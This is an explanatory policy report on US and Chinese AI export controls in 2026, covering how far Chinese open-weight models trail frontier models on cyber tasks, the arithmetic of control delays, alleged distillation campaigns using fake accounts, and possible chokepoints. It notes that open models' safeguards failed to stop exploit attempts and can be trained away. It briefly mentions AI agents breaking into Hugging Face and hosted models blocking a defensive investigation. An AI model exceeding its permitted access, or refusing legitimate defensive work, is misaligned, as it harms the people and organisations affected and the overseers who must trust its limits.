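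Developers can also release a deliberately weakened model, as Netscape did when it released a browser with weaker encryption abroad. But a user who has the weights can retrain the model to recover some of the capabilities the developer removed.

Foreign availability did the most to undermine the encryption controls. By the late 1990s, foreign customers could buy encryption products as strong as the American ones. In 2026, foreign customers could download Chinese AI models that trailed the best American models by several months.

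### How far GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 trail

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, four days after the order against Anthropic, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai must have trained the model before the order was issued, though an article in Lawfare, which dates the release to June 13, describes it as the market's reply to the order. BIS had put the company, under its former name Zhipu, on an export blacklist in January 2025. The listing restricts exports to Z.ai but does not stop anyone from downloading its models.

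Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), released its weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Few people can therefore run the full model at home, but a company, an intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough hardware.

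CAISI estimates how difficult each test task is and how capable each model is, then places all models on one scale. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI can then look for when American models first reached a newer Chinese model's score.

Britain's AISI compares cyber skills more directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, and simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps.

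Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models from all countries had trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In January 2026 it put the average gap between Chinese and American models since 2023 at about seven months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics | About 8 months |
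| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General ability, which matched GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber ability, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, on which it matched Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, in which it matched Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability of open-weight models | About 3 months, on average |
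| Epoch AI, January 2026 | General ability of Chinese models | About 7 months, on average |

Neither agency gives a comparable figure for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models also gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

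### Why the estimates differ

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. A developer may also train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but is unlikely to have seen a private test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on the private test.

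Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building web pages, in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. Arena's rankings come from users who compare answers and vote for the one they prefer. A model can rank highly by building attractive web pages without being able to take over a browser.

A lag measured in months also depends on how quickly the best models were improving. If they barely improve for half a year, a small difference in ability looks like a long lag, while a large difference may look like a short lag after a sudden jump. AISI warns that GLM-5.2 matching a February model does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the two closed models behind April's jump in cyber ability.

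The cyber results are more useful than the general ones for judging an export control on Mythos-class models. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6 to 10 months during most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. It considers the long simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model may fail one by losing track of its plan rather than for lack of cyber skill.

### What four to eight months can buy

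Suppose an open model matches a closed model *L* days after the closed model's release. If a government imposes a control *d* days after that release and keeps it for *r* days, the control denies users the ability for at most:

min(*r*, *L* − *d*)

Commerce issued its order three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and lifted it after 18 days. If open models lag by four to eight months (about 122 to 243 days), the order covered between 7% and 15% of the time before an open equivalent would be expected. Even a permanent order would have limited access to this level of capability only until October 2026 with a four-month lag, or February 2027 with an eight-month lag. Kimi K3 failed to take full control in the browser test, which suggests that open models may take longer to catch up on the hardest cyber tasks.

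AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a software maker needs six weeks to repair a flaw and its customers need ten more to install the update, the work takes 112 days. A four-month lag barely covers that, and an eight-month lag leaves more than four months to spare. But the June shutdown took the model away from defenders too.

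The delay is also worth less if existing open models are already good enough for an attack. Kimi K3 completed one of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

AISI estimates that one such attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6, so retrying with a cheap open model costs little. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real networks are harder to attack because staff may notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

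The developers' safeguards would have done little to stop such an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting exploits or attacks in the tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the exploit-writing tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. Someone who runs either model privately can also train it to stop refusing.

### How distillation works

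In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. With access to the teacher's weights, the developer can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. An API usually provides only the text, which is less informative but still useful, especially if it shows how the teacher solved a problem.

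Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes contentious when a developer distills a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms.

A student model learns mostly from the teacher answers it is trained on, so a developer that never asks about exploits, or whose requests the teacher's classifiers block, gets little training material on them. That may be one reason Kimi K3 trailed by so much on exploits, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible cause. Moonshot may instead have had too little computing power or chosen different priorities.

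### Anthropic's accusations and the evidence

In a letter dated June 10, two days before the order, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that, according to the letter, the operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* adds that Anthropic made the accusation to senators and White House officials. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

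The campaign works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26

An ordinary programmer could easily send as many prompts as each account in the campaign did, so Anthropic would have had to find links between accounts, such as shared payment details or similar prompts. If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, the campaign produced about 29 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a training set of 40 trillion. That is too little to replace a model's main training, but it could be valuable afterward, when developers teach a model to write code or use tools.

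ARY News' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of massive 'distillation' attack on Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February of using over 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which leaves a small share for DeepSeek. In January 2025, OpenAI had also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

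Anthropic can count the requests it received, but it can less easily prove who sent them or what they did with the answers, and outsiders cannot check its account records. It also has an interest in persuading officials to restrict Chinese competitors. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, the campaign ended four days before the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so neither model could have been distilled through its public release. Anthropic claims that distilling its other models helped China move toward the abilities of Mythos Preview.

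### Responses to distillation

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. A control on weights, such as the former 4E091, would not have helped, because the distiller never receives the weights. An article in Just Security treats model outputs as a separate and largely neglected problem for export law, since an adversary can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights. Few of the outputs useful for training would count as controlled technology, because most contain ordinary code or reasoning.

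Developers can sue for breach of contract, and laws against computer fraud might cover fake accounts. Copyright is a doubtful basis for a claim because American law requires a human author. Winning damages from a company in China would also be difficult. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Sanctions could hurt a company with international business, such as Alibaba, and might deter others, but they would not remove the capabilities a model had already gained through distillation.

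Developers can act sooner with technical measures, such as checking identities, limiting the number of requests, closing linked accounts and showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures make distillation harder, but honest customers lose privacy, speed or useful detail. Anthropic already prohibited use of Claude from China and by most Chinese-owned companies, so if its accusation is accurate, thousands of accounts got past those restrictions.

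### Where export controls can still act

Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of weights when they publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be something that a developer or user needs, that the United States can withhold and that others cannot readily supply.

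Chips come closest to meeting those conditions. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in the 2025 rule. A company renting just under the November rule's computing limit would need about two years for a run of that size. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS also required licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. But Chinese developers trained GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 despite earlier chip controls, and new controls would not affect the copies already in circulation.

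BIS can also try to control weights through hardware, by attaching conditions to the chips it allows into China. Under its January 2026 rule, cloud companies that receive H200-class chips must commit not to transfer weights trained on them, according to the National Law Review. But once a model was online, BIS would struggle to prove which chips its developer had used.

Restricting access to closed models is another possible way to limit distillation, because distillers need those models' answers. Companies that offer closed models can reduce large distillation campaigns by identifying accounts that work together, but they cannot reliably exclude a few careful users who pose as foreign or American businesses. Withholding answers would slow developers that depend on distillation but have little effect on those that can train good models without it.

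Requiring a license before publication could keep an American developer's weights off the internet. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a safety review has no force unless the government can restrict open models that fail it. The article also quotes the objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. That objection is strong only after publication, because until then the weights have a single holder. The greater difficulty is that the United States cannot require a Chinese developer in China to get a license, and limiting American developers might leave Chinese models with more of the market.

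Cloud companies could refuse to host a dangerous open model. This would inconvenience ordinary customers who don't own chips, but an attacker could use a foreign provider or a private cluster. Blocking Americans from using Chinese models would be an import restriction, and it would also affect defenders. The Atlantic Council reports that after the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work.

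Supporters of controls can accept most of these limits and still want the delay. An article in Just Security argues that export controls "may buy time" and make a rival's path to the frontier harder, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI. For cybersecurity, a few months may be enough, because flaws that defenders fix in that time stay fixed after an open model catches up. The delay is less useful to officials who want a lasting lead, since they would have to regain that lead with every new model. A ban on one closed model loses its value as soon as an open equivalent appears, whereas chip controls slow many future models at once.

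### China's controls on its own models

China can restrict technology exports through a catalog that its Commerce Ministry maintains. It added algorithms to the catalog in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). On October 16, 2026, the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies and banning the export of six of them outright, according to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

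Under the draft, a company would need a license to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities or other measures, such as usage or safety.

ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that met the first test, but counted four that met the second, including Kimi K3. Many large Chinese models use only a small fraction of their parameters at a time, so the size test covers some that a compute threshold would miss.

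The draft treats API access the opposite way from the June 12 order. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API without a license, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would be an export. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt. A spokesperson quoted in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, promised automatic licenses for open-source work, which would let exports proceed once the developer had registered them.

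The license requirements were still proposals in late November, so Beijing had not yet used them to stop a developer from publishing weights. However, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. China had also shown that it would act on individual deals. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the purchase fell through after Chinese authorities examined it under investment review rules. ChinaTalk notes that the draft would also make such a deal an export that needs a license.

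Developers were already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Alibaba may also have wanted to earn more from its cloud service. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off open models but is not doing so now. If other Chinese developers keep their best weights private, open models could fall further behind the frontier even while Chinese closed models catch up. An American control on a closed model would then gain more time than it did in June.
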